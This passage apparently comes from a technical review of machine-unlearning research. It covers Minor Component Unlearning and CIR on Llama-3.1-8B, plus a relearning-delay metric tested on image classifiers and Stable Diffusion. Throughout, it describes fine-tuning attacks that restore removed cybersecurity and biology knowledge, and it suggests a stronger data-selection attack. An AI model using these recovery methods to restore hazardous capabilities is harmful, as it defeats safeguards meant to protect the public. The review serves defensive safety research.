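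Unlearning along minor directions requires larger weight changes. Moving the weights a distance d changes the layer's output on a typical forget-set input by about σd, so when σ is ten times smaller, the weights have to move ten times as far for the same effect. This does little harm if other inputs also barely vary in that direction, but if they do vary, the model loses abilities the developer wanted to keep.

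Xiao and colleagues propose *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), which removes the average vector and the leading components from a layer's representations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss mainly acts on minor directions. The linear calculation fits another team's method, CIR, more directly, because the curvature in a linear layer depends on the layer's inputs and on the gradients at its output. CIR filters both before updating the weights, while MCU filters the representations.

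The paper's derivation is looser for representations. It assumes a neural tangent kernel that treats every direction equally, but with such a kernel, training on the squared error of the representations would restore all directions at the same rate. The paper instead argues from the size of the gradients that the rate is proportional to σ², and does not fully derive this step. It also argues that minor directions never recover, however long the attacker trains, because they contain details specific to single examples that average out over a batch. In the linear layer, by contrast, recovery is eventually complete whenever σ is above zero.

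### Minor-direction unlearning in language models

The main experiments removed knowledge of cybersecurity, biology or the dates of historical events from Llama-3.1-8B. The developer unlearned the whole forget set. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on 80% of that set, for 100 epochs in the cybersecurity and biology experiments, and tested it on questions about the other 20%. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing gives about 25. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers to be perpendicular to the original ones. SAM is an existing technique that looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

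| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

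CIR provided most of the protection. MCU alone lowered accuracy after the attack by only one to four points. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy by another three to six points, although SAM did better on cybersecurity. The three versions with CIR scored about 65% on MMLU, the same as the original model.

The CIR models started from different accuracies, so Xiao and colleagues also compared models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. MCU still lowered accuracy after the attack, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. It needed more unlearning steps, 208 instead of 96 on cybersecurity.

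A further test supports the claim that the choice of direction matters. Removing 32 random directions instead of the leading ones gave 37.6% accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack, about the same as without MCU. Removing 32 directions from the middle of the ranking gave 36.9%.

The theory depends on the attacker's data having the same dominant directions as the forget set. If the attacker found data that varied strongly along a direction the developer considered minor, σ would be large for that data and recovery would be fast. The experiments don't test this, because the attacker always trained on part of the forget set. Xiao and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller forget sets, but this changed only the amount of data.

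In one test with a different objective, the attacker trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the same 80% of the data. Accuracy on cybersecurity reached 35.8% with CIR alone and 28.7% with MCU added. This is a useful check on the method, but a real attacker who had the original model would have no reason to repair the unlearned one.

### Relearning convergence delay

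*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proposes a single number for resistance to relearning. It is the difference between the model's error on the forget set and the lowest error it could reach, summed over the whole attack. A model that relearns quickly gets a low score.

For a strongly convex, smooth loss and gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest curvature, they prove that

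delay ≤ κ × (initial excess loss).

The proof uses the classical convergence rate, under which the excess loss after t steps is at most exp(−t/κ) times its initial value. Integrating this bound over time gives κ times the initial value. The proof also assumes that the condition number κ never rises during training. A linear model with squared loss satisfies this assumption because its Hessian is constant.

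This is again only an upper bound, but in the linear model one can calculate the delay exactly. Let hᵢ be the curvature along direction i and cᵢ the initial error along it. Summing the excess loss over all steps gives

delay = Σᵢ cᵢ² / (2η(2 − ηhᵢ)).

If η is at most one over the largest curvature, every term lies between cᵢ²/(4η) and cᵢ²/(2η). The delay therefore depends mainly on the squared distance between the released weights and the attacker's optimum, and κ has little effect once that distance and η are fixed.

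The two starting points from the earlier example, with curvatures 1 and 0.001 and η = 1, show what the delay score measures. From (1, 1), the score is 0.75 and its upper bound is about 500. From (0, 1), the score is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5. The first model scores three times as high as the second even though it relearns almost everything in one step, because a high initial loss that lasts one step can add more to the score than a small loss that lasts for hundreds.

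Tran and Woo's unlearning method trains on the retained data while raising the loss on the forget set, mixing a little random noise into the weights at every step, or both. They argue that the noise gradually returns the model to a random starting state, where the condition number is higher. This explanation doesn't apply to a linear model with squared loss, because its condition number doesn't depend on the weights. But noise can still delay relearning in that model by moving the weights away from the attacker's optimum.

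### Results on image models

For image classifiers, the attacker trained the model on the full forget set for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. The score was the sum of the error rates after each epoch, so a higher score means slower relearning. Tran and Woo compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, random relabelling of the forget set, and two published methods, SCRUB and SALUN. In one comparison, a model retrained without the forget set scored 44.9, compared with 30.8 for random relabelling, 8.4 for SCRUB and 4.3 for fine-tuning. The retrained model is a natural benchmark because a model with a strong certificate should relearn at about the same speed. By that standard, the models produced by fine-tuning and SCRUB kept much of the information from the forget set.

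One set of tests removed a random 30% of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, from a ResNet50 classifier. The version with noise differed from the retrained model by 2.4 percentage points on average across accuracy and a privacy test, while the four baselines differed by 5.0 to 11.5 points. Tran and Woo report that their method also had high delay scores. Varying the attacker's step size from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ mostly preserved the ranking of the methods, although in some tests the methods' scores were almost indistinguishable at the smallest step size.

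The advantage disappeared with Stable Diffusion, where the attacker used Adam. Adding noise to ESD, an existing method, reduced the unlearned model's share of nude images from 41% to 22%. But its delay score also fell, from 538 to 524, so it relearned slightly faster. With both noise and a raised forget-set loss, the score was 517. After relearning, all the models produced images much like those of the original. Tran and Woo attribute the result to Adam and acknowledge that their theory covers only gradient descent.

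Tran and Woo's bound applies to an attacker who trains on the forget set that defines the condition number, and their classifier experiments gave the attacker no other data. In language models, Xu and colleagues compared attackers given equal amounts of the forget set, related retained data or unrelated text. The forget set restored the lost knowledge fastest, which suggests that Tran and Woo tested a fairly demanding attack. But none of these sources was chosen to vary strongly along the minor directions that MCU relies on, so an attacker who selected data for that purpose might do better.
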